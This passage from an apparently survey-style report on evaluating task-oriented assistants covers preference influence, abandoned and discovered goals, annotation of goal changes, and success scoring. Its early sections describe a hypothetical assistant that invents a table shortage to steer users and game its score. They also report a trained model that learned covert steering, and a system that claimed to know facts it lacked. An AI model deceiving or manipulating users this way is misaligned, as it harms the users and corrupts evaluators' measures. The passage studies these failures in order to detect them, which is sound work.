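In Bob's case, this caution rules out everything except doing nothing, because Bob and his converted self disagree about every action the system could take. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that doing nothing always passes, so ParetoUD would probably recommend it too often in practice.

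### Good advice changes goals too

Kanwal and Tran also question the aim of avoiding influence. They describe influence on preferences as "neither bad nor avoidable", and review psychological research which suggests that people often form preferences while choosing. Carroll and colleagues accept part of this argument, because a tutor or therapist who didn't change how a person thinks would be of little use.

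The same applies to booking a table. The assistant might truthfully mention that the cheap restaurant is up two flights of stairs. If the fifth guest uses a wheelchair, the user has a good reason to choose the moderately priced restaurant on the ground floor. Scoring against the opening request would penalise the assistant for this advice, as would a rule that gives no credit for changes the assistant prompts.

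So the evaluator needs a way to separate good reasons for a change from bad ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that the preference a system should follow depends on why the earlier and later ones differ. A change that comes from careful thought has a better claim to be followed than one that comes from overlooking some of the information. Carroll and colleagues found that an evaluator can't make this distinction from the mathematics alone. If they kept Bob's numbers but changed the story behind them, the influence could seem desirable.

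Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how a system may change someone. Three of their five limits bear directly on the booking example:

- **Bounded influence** limits how far and how fast the user's preferences move away from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity** requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a preference don't grow, on average.
- **Reflective endorsement** limits how much the user, looking back at the end, would rather things had gone differently.

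If the baseline is no assistant, bounded influence can't distinguish Y from the assistant that mentions the stairs, because both move the user from cheap to moderate. A better baseline might be a competent human clerk, who would also mention the stairs but wouldn't invent a shortage of cheap tables. Kanwal and Tran allow for this choice, suggesting a human tutor as the baseline for educational software.

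Epistemic integrity does separate them, because Y gives users a false belief about availability, while the advice about the stairs fills a gap in what the user knows. Reflective endorsement works only if Y's users find out about the cheap tables, because users who still believe the lie have no reason to regret their booking.

Kanwal and Tran present these limits as a mathematical sketch and leave open how to measure them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question to whole populations, examining how systems that follow people's preferences interact with changing conditions and with the connections between people.

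### Checks an evaluator could use

The most direct remedy for System Y is to score against the opening request whenever the database could satisfy it, and against the final goal otherwise. X would keep its 70 points and Y would get zero, though Y would get 95 if no cheap tables were available. But this rule also penalizes a system when users change their own minds. If ten of X's 70 successful users had decided for themselves that they wanted a moderately priced restaurant, and X had booked one, X's score would fall to 60.

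Checking whether the assistant's statements were true avoids that problem. The evaluator would accept the final goal unless a false statement had led the user to it. This check catches Y and accepts the advice about the stairs. It also catches an assistant that searches the wrong day and honestly reports no cheap tables. That seems right for a success score, because the user misses the cheap table whether the assistant lied or made a mistake. A developer would still want to know whether the cause was a bug or a learned habit of lying.

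However, an assistant can steer a user without saying anything false. It could show only moderately priced restaurants and let the user assume there were no others. There is no false claim in the question about the weather in New York either.

Williams and colleagues tested a related remedy. They used another model, GPT-4o mini, to identify harmful conversations, then removed those conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. A truth check could well have the same effect if developers used it as part of the training reward. It would be safer as a test that doesn't influence training.

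An evaluator could also tell users the missing facts afterwards and ask whether they would make the same choice. Most of Y's users would presumably say no when they learned that a cheap table had been available, while the user with the wheelchair guest would say yes. The answers might be too favourable to the assistant, because people often come to value an option more after choosing it, as Kanwal and Tran note, citing earlier psychological research.

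An evaluator with several systems to compare can look for influence without judging individual conversations. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences people if their preferences develop differently than they would have without it. An evaluator usually can't observe what would have happened without any assistant, but can assign similar users with the same opening requests to different assistants and compare their final goals. In the invented case, 95 of Y's 100 users ended up wanting a moderate table and none of X's did, although the same tables were available. Unusually good advice could produce a similar gap, so the evaluator would still have to read some conversations to find out what changed the users' minds.

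## What counts as success when the user abandons or discovers a goal?

An evaluator can compare users' final goals across assistants only if the users had final goals. A user who gives up partway may have none. A user who begins with a vague wish may end with a definite goal, but the evaluator then has no definite starting goal to compare it with.

Suppose someone asks for a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre. The assistant names one and gives its phone number, and the person never writes again. They may have phoned and booked a table, found the suggestion useless and tried another app, or dropped the plan because their friends called off the dinner. The transcript is the same in all three cases, but the first is a success, the second is a failure, and the third is little evidence of how well the assistant did.

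### Good abandonment in web search

Search engine developers faced this problem before assistant developers did. They treated a click on a result as a sign that the searcher was satisfied, and a search that ended without a click as a bad sign. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) argued in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* that many searches without clicks had succeeded. They use the term "good abandonment" for cases where the results page itself meets the searcher's need, so the searcher has no reason to click or search again. The term is slightly misleading, because the searcher achieves the goal and abandons only the page.

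Li and colleagues sampled 3,600 Google queries from one week in 2008, each followed by no click and no further query for 24 hours. They first judged, from the query alone, whether an ideal results page could have answered it. A currency conversion qualified, but a search for free ringtones did not, because the person wanted a download. The table shows the share of abandoned queries that qualified, including those marked "maybe".

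| Country | Mobile phone | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper limits, since the logs don't record what people needed or whether they got it. When Li and colleagues checked the pages Google had returned, they judged that the page clearly or possibly met the user's need in 70% of the qualifying mobile queries and 56% of the qualifying computer queries. For example, someone who searched for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport to New York City got no answer on the page and probably left without one.

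If a user goes silent after an assistant answers a factual question, the silence may be even weaker evidence of failure than it is in web search, because the assistant's reply usually contains the whole answer. Silence is stronger evidence of failure when the user wanted an action. For example, if the assistant asks for confirmation before booking a table and the user doesn't reply, the table isn't booked.

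How silence is scored can change the success rate considerably. Suppose that in 100 conversations, 60 users confirm that they got what they wanted and 40 stop replying. Counting every silence as a failure gives a success rate of 60%. Applying the lowest and highest rates in the table to the silent users gives 68% and 82%. There is no reason to expect rates from 2008 searches to hold for assistants, but the range is too wide to ignore in most benchmarks.

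Some people also leave for reasons unrelated to the results. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked searchers why they abandoned their searches, both as they left and in a later survey, and found that one in five abandonments was unrelated to satisfaction.

### How well can anyone tell from the record?

In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues tested whether behaviour on the page could separate good abandonment from bad. They asked 60 people to answer five small questions on a phone, such as the hair colour of a favourite celebrity, and to rate their satisfaction after each. They also paid judges to label 3,895 abandoned queries from a digital assistant's logs. The judges saw each query, a screenshot of its results, and the queries before and after it.

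Even with all of this, the first two judges agreed on only 73% of the queries (kappa = 0.46). A program that used signals such as scrolling and the time each answer was visible was 75% accurate. Total time on the page had no significant correlation with satisfaction, so a long pause before leaving would not have helped the judges much.

Conversations contain more words than searches, but users seldom explain why they are leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found farewells in 23.2%, 11.8% and 11.5% of conversations in three chatbot datasets. Farewells were more common in long conversations, where the rate sometimes exceeded 50%. The conversations were mostly social, and a goodbye is more natural in a social chat than after a request for a phone number.

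Users also rarely complain, even in conversations they dislike. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 test cases built from conversations that users of a Chinese assistant had explicitly rated negatively. Only 11.5% of the cases contained a verbal complaint, although 39.7% contained an attempt by the user to recover from the problem. An evaluator who looked only for complaints would have missed most of these conversations.

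Rejecting a suggestion can also look like abandoning the goal. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 conversations about possible purchases. One user rejected the suggested accommodation because of its cost and distance, but did not say the trip was cancelled. None of the 67 users reported buying anything or giving up. The study therefore classifies all the outcomes as unobserved, which is more accurate than reporting that nobody bought anything.

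A scorer of assistant conversations could use the same category. These are some possible endings to the restaurant conversation:

| How the conversation ends | Best-supported reading | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| "Great, I'll call them now." | Need met | The number may be wrong |
| "We're staying in tonight after all." | No longer worth pursuing | Could be a polite way to give up |
| User repeats the request twice, then stops | Assistant failed | User may have found a restaurant elsewhere |
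| "Never mind." | User has stopped trying | Doesn't show why |
| No reply to a complete answer | Unknown | All three explanations remain possible |

The user's history can help show whether an abandoned search succeeded. *Context-Aware Web Search Abandonment Prediction* (2014) criticises earlier models for ignoring how an abandoned search relates to previous ones. For example, someone who gives up on the same question three days in a row probably hasn't found the answer.

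A user's explicit "never mind" doesn't show who was responsible for a failed conversation. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), one simulated customer gives up as soon as the agent refuses a request. In some cases, company policy then requires the agent to take a callback number and notify a manager, but the customer leaves before the agent can do either. With this customer, 7.7% of conversations failed only because of how they ended, compared with 1.3% with a neutral customer, while the share of wrong decisions was about the same.

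So the agents' scores fell even though their decisions were about as good as before. The drop is fair if an agent could have mentioned the manager in the same message as the refusal, which might have persuaded the customer to stay. It is less fair if the agent couldn't have known the customer was about to leave. A score that combines the decision and the ending can't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator should report the two separately.

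### People who can't yet say what they want

Discovering a goal creates the opposite difficulty, because the user's initial goal is missing or unreliable. Librarians and designers of search systems studied this problem long before language models existed.

In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) start from what they call an anomalous state of knowledge. A person recognises that something is missing from their understanding of a subject but can't specify what would fill the gap, because that would require some of the knowledge they lack. A system that looks for the closest match to the person's request is therefore matching the wrong thing, so they propose that it work from a description of the person's problem instead.

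In *The Design of Browsing and Berrypicking Techniques for the Online Search Interface*, Bates (1989) goes further and argues that the need itself changes during a search. Each document can give the reader a new idea of what to look for. People collect useful pieces as they search, like someone picking berries from scattered bushes, and no single set of results at the end satisfies the whole search.

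The two accounts suggest different ways to score a conversation. If the user has a stable problem but can't express it, an evaluator can ignore the wording of the opening request and check whether the problem was solved. For example, someone with a persistent cough may ask about air purifiers, and an assistant could help by finding out about the cough. In a berrypicking search, there may be no single problem to check at the end. A student who reads about Roman roads, then Roman trade, and finally chooses to write about olive oil may have benefited from all three stages.

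A person who discovers a goal through drafts may be recognising an old preference or forming a new one. The essay writer in *DiscoverLLM*, for example, rejected drafts until a restrained but revealing tone felt right, which is consistent with either.

### Closed and open goals

Laboratory tests usually avoid users who abandon or discover a goal by giving participants a detailed scenario. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) studied what such tests miss in *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation*. They recruited 20 people from a technology company, split them into two equal groups, and asked each person to hold five conversations with GALAXY, a system trained on MultiWOZ and similar data.

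The closed-goal group received hotel and restaurant scenarios from MultiWOZ, which GALAXY had the data to handle. The open-goal group received parts of the same scenarios plus one or two realistic requests that GALAXY couldn't handle, such as a restaurant that accepts dogs. After each conversation, participants reported whether they had finished it and whether they had met any significant inconvenience.

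| Result | Closed goals | Open goals |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50 | 49 |
| Finished without inconvenience | 24 | 4 |
| Finished with inconvenience (estimate) | 18 | 22 |
| Broken off by the user (estimate) | 8 | 23 |
| Turns with an irrelevant reply | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| Turns where GALAXY pretended to handle a request | 2.4% | 23.6% |

The two estimated rows come from a severity scale on which a conversation scored 0 if it ended normally, 1 if it ended normally with some inconvenience, and 2 if the user broke it off. The average was 0.68 for closed goals and 1.39 for open ones. These averages and the counts in the second row imply that users broke off about 16% of closed-goal conversations and 47% of open-goal ones.

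A test that uses only closed scenarios could therefore make abandonment look much rarer than it is among people who don't know a system's limits. But the open-goal rate doesn't estimate how often real users give up, because Kim and colleagues deliberately included requests that would fail. They also asked participants to repeat themselves up to twice after a wrong reply, which may have kept some in the conversation longer and annoyed others. GALAXY is also small by current standards.

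The open-goal group read their goals before the conversation, as the closed-goal group did, rather than discovering them during it. The study therefore tests requests outside a system's range, but not the essay writer's situation.

Participants in either group could continue with goals of their own if GALAXY couldn't serve the assigned one. A check against the scenario would have missed those goals. Participants' own reports were also incomplete, because they mentioned irrelevant and repetitive replies but not that GALAXY pretended to have information it lacked. When one participant asked whether a branch of the restaurant chain Wagamama was pet-friendly, GALAXY said yes without having that information, and the participant went on to book. Someone could finish that conversation satisfied and find out only at the restaurant that pets weren't allowed.

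GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger language model, had the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues gave it selected conversations, it avoided most of GALAXY's other errors, but it told the user that Wagamama didn't allow pets, which it couldn't check either.

### Watching goals during the conversation

An evaluator could avoid guessing at goals by keeping a visible list that the user can check. In *OnGoal*, Coscia, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a chat program that does this. After each message, a language model extracts the user's goals, combines or replaces those that overlap, and judges whether the latest reply confirms, contradicts or ignores each one. The user can open an explanation of each judgment, supported by passages from the reply.

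In a test of the program, 20 people had 15 minutes to produce an article with the help of a language model. Each had to please two imaginary bosses with three goals each. One boss wanted informal language, storytelling and rich imagery, while the other wanted formal language, evidence and facts. Ten people used the full program, and ten used a version that listed the goals without judging them.

The six goals stayed the same throughout, so the study doesn't test users whose assigned goals change. But some participants did shift their priorities, focusing on one pair of conflicting goals at a time, and some changed their minds about whether a reply had met a goal after reading the program's explanation.

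Participants with the full program said that reviewing their progress took less effort, rating it 2.0 on a five-point scale compared with 3.2 for the other group. They also felt more often that the replies met their goals. By the program's count, though, the replies met an average of 3.7 of the six goals in this group and 3.8 in the other. The articles don't seem to have been better, at least by that measure, so the displayed judgments probably made users more favourable. One participant changed a "no" to a "yes" after seeing examples in the text that they had missed.

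That change may have been correct, since a tired reader can overlook a metaphor. But participants rated the program's judgments only 2.9 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 4.1 for its extraction of goals. One described "fighting the LLM for what I wanted". An evaluator who wants users to confirm their goals as they form should therefore show them the list without the verdicts, as Coscia and colleagues did for the comparison group. Even a bare list could influence someone who is still deciding, because it makes a passing idea look like a requirement.

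### Ratings and criteria for open-ended work

User ratings don't require a stated goal, so an evaluator can collect them whether the user abandons a goal or discovers one. They are less useful for abandonment, because people who leave in frustration may not rate the conversation. Most users in UXBench Pro gave little or no feedback in the month before their conversation, so the ratings come disproportionately from people who like to give them.

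A low rating may also reflect an impossible request. Hong and colleagues used language models to check whether disliked conversations contained a real fault by the assistant and would make useful test cases, and kept 58.5% of them. Among the final cases, the most common problems were long-windedness, misunderstanding the user and incomplete work, while factual errors accounted for only 6.8%. The assistant may have made few factual errors, or, as the Wagamama example suggests, users may seldom penalise errors they can't see.

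Another approach is to judge how well the user and the system worked together. *Hallmarks of Human-Machine Collaboration* (Kozierok, Aberdeen and colleagues, 2021) presents a list of criteria developed for a research programme run by DARPA, the agency behind Communicator. The programme's systems helped people write stories, compose music, build structures from blocks and study the biology of cancer. Most of these tasks have no single correct result, and often no obvious end point.

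The criteria, or hallmarks, fall under eight broad properties, such as awareness of context and the ability to recover from misunderstandings. One criterion is whether the partners "negotiate or collaboratively shape goals or approaches", which directly covers discovery. Others are whether the machine adapts to goals the person has only implied and whether it gives the person new ideas. Evaluators read logs to see how often a system meets some of the criteria, survey users about others, and may ask outsiders whether the joint product is better than one person's work.

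For the essay writer, this approach could credit the early drafts for helping to define the right tone, even though the writer rejected them. Under the hallmarks, a collaboration also needs only one advantage over working alone to be worthwhile: it can be easier, be more enjoyable, or lead to a better result.

In a later article, *Assessing Open-Ended Human-Computer Collaboration Systems* (2021), the same researchers explain why they don't add the hallmarks into a total. Some hallmarks matter more than others, depending on the activity, and a system that meets a few very well may be more useful than one that barely meets many. This makes the list better for finding faults in one system than for ranking several. The list could also give an assistant credit for steering the user, because talking a user into an easier essay counts as helping to shape the goal.

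### Asking users afterwards

The remaining option is to ask people what they wanted and whether they got it. Their answers can reveal facts missing from the transcript, such as a phone call to the restaurant or a cancelled dinner. They can also distinguish a deliberate change of plan from a forgotten detail. The difficulty is that people answer after learning how the conversation ended.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known than it was beforehand. People can misremember their own wishes in a similar way. Once the essay writer has a restrained draft, that tone may seem so obviously right that they remember having wanted it from the beginning. An evaluator who believed their report would mistake a goal they discovered during the conversation for one they had all along, and would blame the assistant for missing a preference that didn't exist until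 its drafts helped create it.

After a failure, users may misreport their goals in ways that favour the assistant. A user who couldn't get a booking may decide that the dinner wasn't important anyway, and report that the goal was no longer worth pursuing. The evaluator would then excuse the assistant's failure. A user who accepted a second choice may remember wanting it all along, which would hide the original request.

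Asking earlier reduces these problems. The evaluator can record the person's own account of their situation at the start, then ask separately at the end what they wanted at the start and what they want now. If their later memory differs from the first record, hindsight has affected the answer. Asking for a reason at the moment of leaving, as in *Leaving So Soon?*, gives people less time to invent a better one.

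Asking the essay writer to choose a tone before the first draft might lead them to invent an answer, though, because they don't have one yet. The question could also make them form a preference earlier than they otherwise would. Following Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, the evaluator could instead ask about the problem, including who will read the essay and what those readers should understand about the lesson. The answers wouldn't specify the right tone, but the assistant wouldn't have influenced them, so the evaluator could compare the final essay with them.

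## How do annotators track goal changes?

Most transcripts come without an explanation from the user of what they wanted, so an annotator has to infer it from the conversation. Every later score depends on that inference.

### The restaurant conversation, turn by turn

An annotator first marks where a goal starts. For each later turn (one user message and the assistant's reply), they decide whether the user is continuing, revising or replacing that goal. These decisions determine which goal applies, and so what the assistant had to achieve. An annotator might label the restaurant conversation as follows:

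| Turn | User | Assistant | Annotator's decision | In force after the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for a cheap Italian table in the centre for four, Friday at 19:00 | Reports that no cheap table is free | A goal starts | Cheap table for four |
| 2 | Accepts a moderate price | Offers a restaurant | Revision | Moderate table for four |
| 3 | Raises the party to five | Confirms that there is room | Revision | Moderate table for five |
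| 4 | Asks for a taxi as well | Quotes the fare | Another goal starts | Moderate table for five, and a taxi |
| 5 | Drops the taxi and asks for the table | Books the table | Taxi abandoned, table achieved | Moderate table for five |

Early annotation mistakes affect how later turns are judged. At turn 2 the user only agrees to a suggestion, so a hurried annotator might mark the turn as a continuation. The goal would then still include "cheap", and the final booking would look wrong. An annotator who thinks the taxi replaces the table will close the table goal at turn 4, leaving no open goal for the booking to achieve.

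### Amazon's goal success rate

In *Mind the Goal*, Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Amazon use a simpler procedure to evaluate AIDA, a workplace assistant that answers employees' questions and handles tasks such as applying for leave. Annotators mark only whether each turn starts a new goal, "yes" or "no". The first turn is always a "yes", and each goal runs until the turn before the next "yes". Follow-ups and clarifications get a "no". Revisions presumably do too, so the labels don't record that the goal changed.

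The annotators are three language models, which work separately and write out their reasoning before answering. They also judge whether each reply succeeded and assign each failed turn one of seven causes. The researchers accept any label that at least two models choose. If all three disagree, human experts decide using the company's written guidelines.

This safeguard probably doesn't cover goal boundaries. The three models can all give different answers only when they choose among the seven causes. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the taxi is a new goal, at least two will always agree. If the researchers count votes label by label, no human would see the case, even if the third model disagreed.

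A goal succeeds only if every turn in it succeeds, so it fails if an employee has to rephrase a question before AIDA answers it correctly. Piskala and colleagues chose this strict rule to emphasise seamless conversations.

The rule is risky when users revise their goals, because the models judge each reply partly by what the user writes next. In the restaurant conversation, a table for four was the right offer at turn 2, but the user's next message asks for a table for five. An annotator who mistakes that revision for a correction will mark the offer as a failure, and the whole goal will then be scored as failed.

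The published counts cover 1,915 goals, of which 1,488 (77.7%) succeeded. Goals that took two or more turns succeeded only 66% of the time. Piskala and colleagues conclude that complex conversations carry a higher risk of failure, but the strict rule would lower the success rate of these goals even if AIDA were equally accurate on every turn. An assistant that got 81% of turns right, with errors falling at random, would complete 66% of two-turn goals. Failures may also make goals longer, since a bad answer makes the user ask again.

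The breakdown of causes is less certain. Each failed goal is labeled with the cause of its earliest failed turn. The results list 164 retrieval failures (AIDA found nothing relevant) under the code E4 and 116 misunderstandings under E1, but in the published prompt E4 stands for misunderstandings. If the models used the prompt's codes and the researchers interpreted them using the other list, misunderstandings were the most common cause of failure. The discrepancy matters for studying goal changes because a missed revision would most naturally count as a misunderstanding.

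In an appendix, Piskala and colleagues compare the models' labels with those of human experts. The labels matched in about 75% of cases. People and models disagreed about segmentation or turn quality in 13% of conversations, and about the cause of failure in 17%. Piskala and colleagues don't report a separate figure for boundaries or correct for chance. Single-turn conversations, about 61% of AIDA's traffic, can't produce a boundary disagreement. If the comparison included many of them, the disagreement rate in longer conversations was higher than 13%. Piskala and colleagues blame unclear guidelines for such disagreements and expect to bring them below 5%.

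The paper's abstract also reports that AIDA improved from 63% to 79% over six months, while the body reports a rise from 64% in February to 78% in April. These could be different parts of the same trend, since a chart covers October 2024 to May 2025, but the second rise is much faster. Some of the improvement could also come from changes in the annotator models, because the researchers use human corrections to update the models' instructions. They could test this by relabeling the early conversations with the latest instructions.

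### When the user returns to an earlier goal

AIDA's method assumes that the turns serving a goal are consecutive. In the restaurant conversation they aren't, because the user asks for a table, moves on to the taxi, and then returns to the table request.

If the annotator marks turn 5 "no", the table booking counts as part of the taxi goal. If they mark it "yes", the conversation has three goals, two of them about the table. In both cases, the original table goal covers turns 1 to 3, where every reply was correct but nobody booked anything. That goal passes, and would still pass if the assistant had forgotten the booking at turn 5. The prompt makes this worse because it tells the models to compare adjacent user messages, so they may never compare turn 5 with turn 3.

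Piskala and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest representing goals as a graph. A simpler remedy is to name each goal and label every turn with the goals it serves. Turns 1 to 3 would be labelled with the table, turn 4 with the taxi, and turn 5 with both. Walker and colleagues did something similar in *PARADISE*, labelling each utterance with every slot it contributes to. The train service's greeting, for example, counts towards all four slots.

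### Predicting boundaries and success together

*Joint Goal Segmentation and Goal Success Prediction on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022, Amazon Alexa AI) describes a single model that finds the goals in a conversation and predicts their outcomes. The data were anonymised conversations from a commercial assistant. For each turn, the model's input includes up to two turns on either side and the time between turns. The model predicts whether the turn begins a goal or falls inside one, and whether the goal is a success, a failure or "unactionable", a category the paper doesn't define. The prediction at a goal's last turn counts as the goal's outcome.

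In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user says "Play Jackson" and hears a Johnny Cash and June Carter song of that name. The user then asks for Michael Jackson and gets his music. Next the user asks for a lamp, the assistant asks which one, and the user says, "No, never mind." They count the music as a success and the lamp as a failure. Under AIDA's strict rule, the music would probably fail too, because the first song was wrong.

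The lamp example also shows why annotators need a separate label for abandonment, because the restaurant user might drop the taxi request in the same words even if the assistant did nothing wrong.

One person labelled each of the about 500,000 conversations in the training set. Of the goals in those conversations, 75% were successes, 14% were unactionable and 11% were failures. For testing, three people labelled each of about 30,000 further conversations, and the majority label became the standard. Wang and colleagues compared the model and a single human annotator with that standard. The table shows the model's lead over the human in percentage points. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, covers only goals with correct boundaries.

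| Conversations | Boundaries correct | Boundaries and outcome correct | F1 score for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 0.0 | +1.4 | −1.0 |
| Several turns | −4.4 | +2.7 | −0.9 |
| All | −3.5 | +2.4 | −0.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model is as accurate as one human annotator. The model was worse than the human at finding boundaries, but it more often got both a goal's boundaries and its outcome right. This may partly be because successes are common. The model did best on successes and slightly worse than the human on failures, for which it had fewer examples. Wang and colleagues don't publish the human's accuracy, so matching one annotator could be a high standard or a low one.

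The narrow window also limits the model. If the restaurant user had spent three turns on the taxi, the model would have judged the return to the table booking without access to the earlier discussion of it. A wider window made no significant difference in their tests, perhaps because people seldom return to an earlier goal when their requests are about music and lamps.

### How well do people agree?

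Passonneau and Litman (1997), in *Discourse Segmentation by Human and Automated Means*, measured how well people agreed on boundaries when given as little guidance as possible. For each of 20 spoken retellings of a short film, seven untrained people divided the transcript wherever they thought the speaker's intention changed. On average, they put a boundary at 16% of the possible places, but individuals ranged from 5.5% to 41.3%.

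Annotators agreed with the majority 89% of the time overall, but only 73% of the time at boundaries. The overall figure is high mainly because most places have no boundary. Two people who each randomly marked 16% of places as boundaries would agree on nearly three-quarters of all places.

Passonneau and Litman therefore also report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha averaged only 0.34 for pairs of people who marked similar numbers of boundaries. Pooling several people's answers gave more consistent results. On four retellings, they split eight annotators into two groups of four and kept only the boundaries that at least three members of a group had marked. Alpha between the two groups' boundaries averaged 0.58.

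A film retelling has one speaker and no request, unlike a conversation in which a user changes a booking. Passonneau and Litman also review work on more similar material. Flammia and Zue (1995) had five people divide 18 task-oriented telephone dialogues by topic, with an average kappa of 0.45. Training and hearing the speech both seem to improve agreement. Hirschberg and Nakatani (1996) found a kappa of at least 0.8 when trained annotators could hear a spontaneous monologue, but 0.63 when they had only the text.

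People agree much better about details. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two people and a language model, GLM-5, separately listed the intent and details in 50 complete queries. Kappa was 0.87 between the two people and 0.83 and 0.81 between each person and the model. These values may be somewhat inflated because the calculation probably counts items that all three left out. The three values couldn't all be so high if it covered only items that at least one of the three had listed.

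Annotators can find it hardest to judge whether the user succeeded. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) asked whether the main task in real chatbot conversations was complete by the end. Two people agreed on 62% of a sample, with a kappa of only 0.25. GPT-4o-mini agreed with one of them on 52% and with the other on 39%. The sample had an unusually large share of rare labels, and Hicke and Tomlinson estimate agreement of 72% and 81% for an ordinary mix. Many of the conversations the model marked incomplete had no concrete task, such as one where the user said only "Hi".

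| What people labelled | Material | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and details | Single queries | Kappa 0.87 |
| Segment starts, trained annotators | Spontaneous monologues, text only | Kappa 0.63 |
| Topic boundaries | Task-oriented telephone dialogues | Kappa 0.45 |
| Changes of intention, untrained pairs | Film retellings, text only | Alpha 0.34 |
| Completion of the main task | Real chatbot conversations | Kappa 0.25 |

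The materials differ too much for an exact ranking. But Walker and colleagues also reported in 1997, from preliminary studies, that people label slots more reliably than other kinds of dialogue segment. The high figure for details also comes from single messages. None of these studies measured how well people agree on the current value after the user has changed it twice.

Annotators sometimes disagree about boundaries because they divide a conversation more or less finely. One may treat a whole evening out as a single goal, while another separates booking the table from booking the taxi. *When F1 Fails* (Coen, 2025) tested programs that find topic boundaries on eight dialogue collections. Changing how readily a program placed boundaries affected its score more than switching to a different program did. Even methods that ignored the meaning of the text scored competitively if they placed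 about as many boundaries as the human annotators. Coen recommends reporting the number of boundaries along with the score. He also cites earlier work in which annotators agreed poorly overall but much better on the most prominent breaks, so they would probably agree more on the start of the taxi request than on any boundary within the table booking.

### Different instructions for language models

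Developers now often use a language model to track goal changes, and it may divide the same conversation differently depending on their instructions. *TRACE* (2026) keeps a clarification, such as "Actually, I meant Y instead of Z," with the original question if it comes within 30 seconds and stays on the same topic. A user who asks for five people straight away is still on the same question, but one who first checks with a friend for a minute may not be.

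*MemSIF* (2026) starts a new segment when a message changes the topic, the focus or the goal. Under a literal reading of this rule, raising the party to five changes the goal, although most annotators would say that it continues the same discussion. The model's input also includes the next few turns. This should help with the taxi request, since the user's return to the table booking shows that the taxi didn't replace it.

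*ThoughtTrace* (2026) uses labels that can record a revision, which yes-or-no boundaries can't. GPT-5.4 compares each user message with the previous one and marks it as extending the task, retrying or revising it, asking for a variation, or making a completely new request. The label for retrying or revising covers both users who repeat a request because the assistant failed and users who want something different, but an evaluator would blame the assistant only in the first case. The scheme has no label for dropping a task.

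In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), GPT-4.1 divided up 815 chat threads from engineers building a large demonstration network. It started a new segment at each new topic but kept exchanges together when the user referred back to earlier messages. In the longest segment, a junior engineer set up a network switch over 42 exchanges, asking about each command. An annotator could count this as one goal or a dozen, and if it were one goal under AIDA's strict rule, an assistant that got 99% of its replies right would still fail it about a third of the time.

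Other systems keep a running list of goals. The system in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* prompts its model to write one entry per objective, not one per slot. "Book a table" would then be a single entry, and changing the price or adding a fifth guest would not alter it. *OnGoal*, by Coscia and colleagues, records more. Its timeline shows how the system combined or replaced goals, and the user can restore a goal that was merged by mistake.

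### What an annotation guide should record

AIDA's labels are enough to calculate its own success rate, but another scorer couldn't use them to judge the same conversations against the opening request. To make that possible, the annotator has to record every version of each goal, including the turn where it began, the kind of change, what led to the change and how that version ended.

| Version | Starts | Kind of change | What led to it | Status |
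|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1: Italian, cheap, centre, Friday, 19:00, four people | Turn 1 | Opening request | User's own request | Superseded at turn 2 |
| Table 2: moderate price, otherwise as before | Turn 2 | Revision | Assistant reported no cheap tables; not verified | Superseded at turn 3 |
| Table 3: five people, otherwise as before | Turn 3 | Revision | User mentioned a fifth guest | Achieved at turn 5 |
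| Taxi 1 | Turn 4 | Addition | User's own request | Abandoned at turn 5, after hearing the fare |

A scorer who uses the opening request compares the booking with Table 1. A scorer who uses the final goal compares it with whatever the user hadn't replaced or abandoned by the end, which here is Table 3. Scoring the goal sequence requires all four rows and the turn numbers, which also show how quickly the assistant followed each change. The statuses record what happened to each goal, not whether the assistant deserves credit, so scorers who disagree about the taxi can still use the same record.

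Annotators should record in a goal's status why the goal is no longer active. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) divides logs of students doing data analysis with an AI assistant into episodes, and its guide ends an episode when the student "succeeds, gives up, or pivots intent". A scorer who knows only that an episode ended can't tell which of these happened.

The guide also needs rules for messages that don't create a new version. Annotators should note any proposal the user rejects, such as moving the table to 20:00, along with its turn number. They should also note whether a late detail was a reveal or an addition, since only reveals belong in Table 1. The guide should allow "unclear" as an answer, because a forced guess could change the recorded opening request without being marked as a guess.

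At least two people should label some of the conversations independently, and the guide should tell them to keep their original answers. When Baumann and colleagues had people rate the success of coding sessions out of 100, the annotators discussed any ratings more than 20 points apart and agreed on a final one. Discussion produces a better final label, but the evaluator has to measure agreement on the ratings from before it. For goal changes, the evaluator should calculate agreement separately for boundaries, kinds of change, values in force and statuses, since an overall percentage could be high even when annotators often disagree about the changes.

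## How are the outcomes of several goals combined into one score?

After an annotator lists the goals in each conversation and marks which ones the assistant achieved, the evaluator has to combine those marks into one score. There is no standard way to do this. Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, reviewed 122 studies and found that researchers measure the same qualities in many ways and don't always report how. The choice of scoring rule matters most when some users have one goal and others have several, because two sensible rules can then rank the same assistants in opposite orders.

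### Five rules

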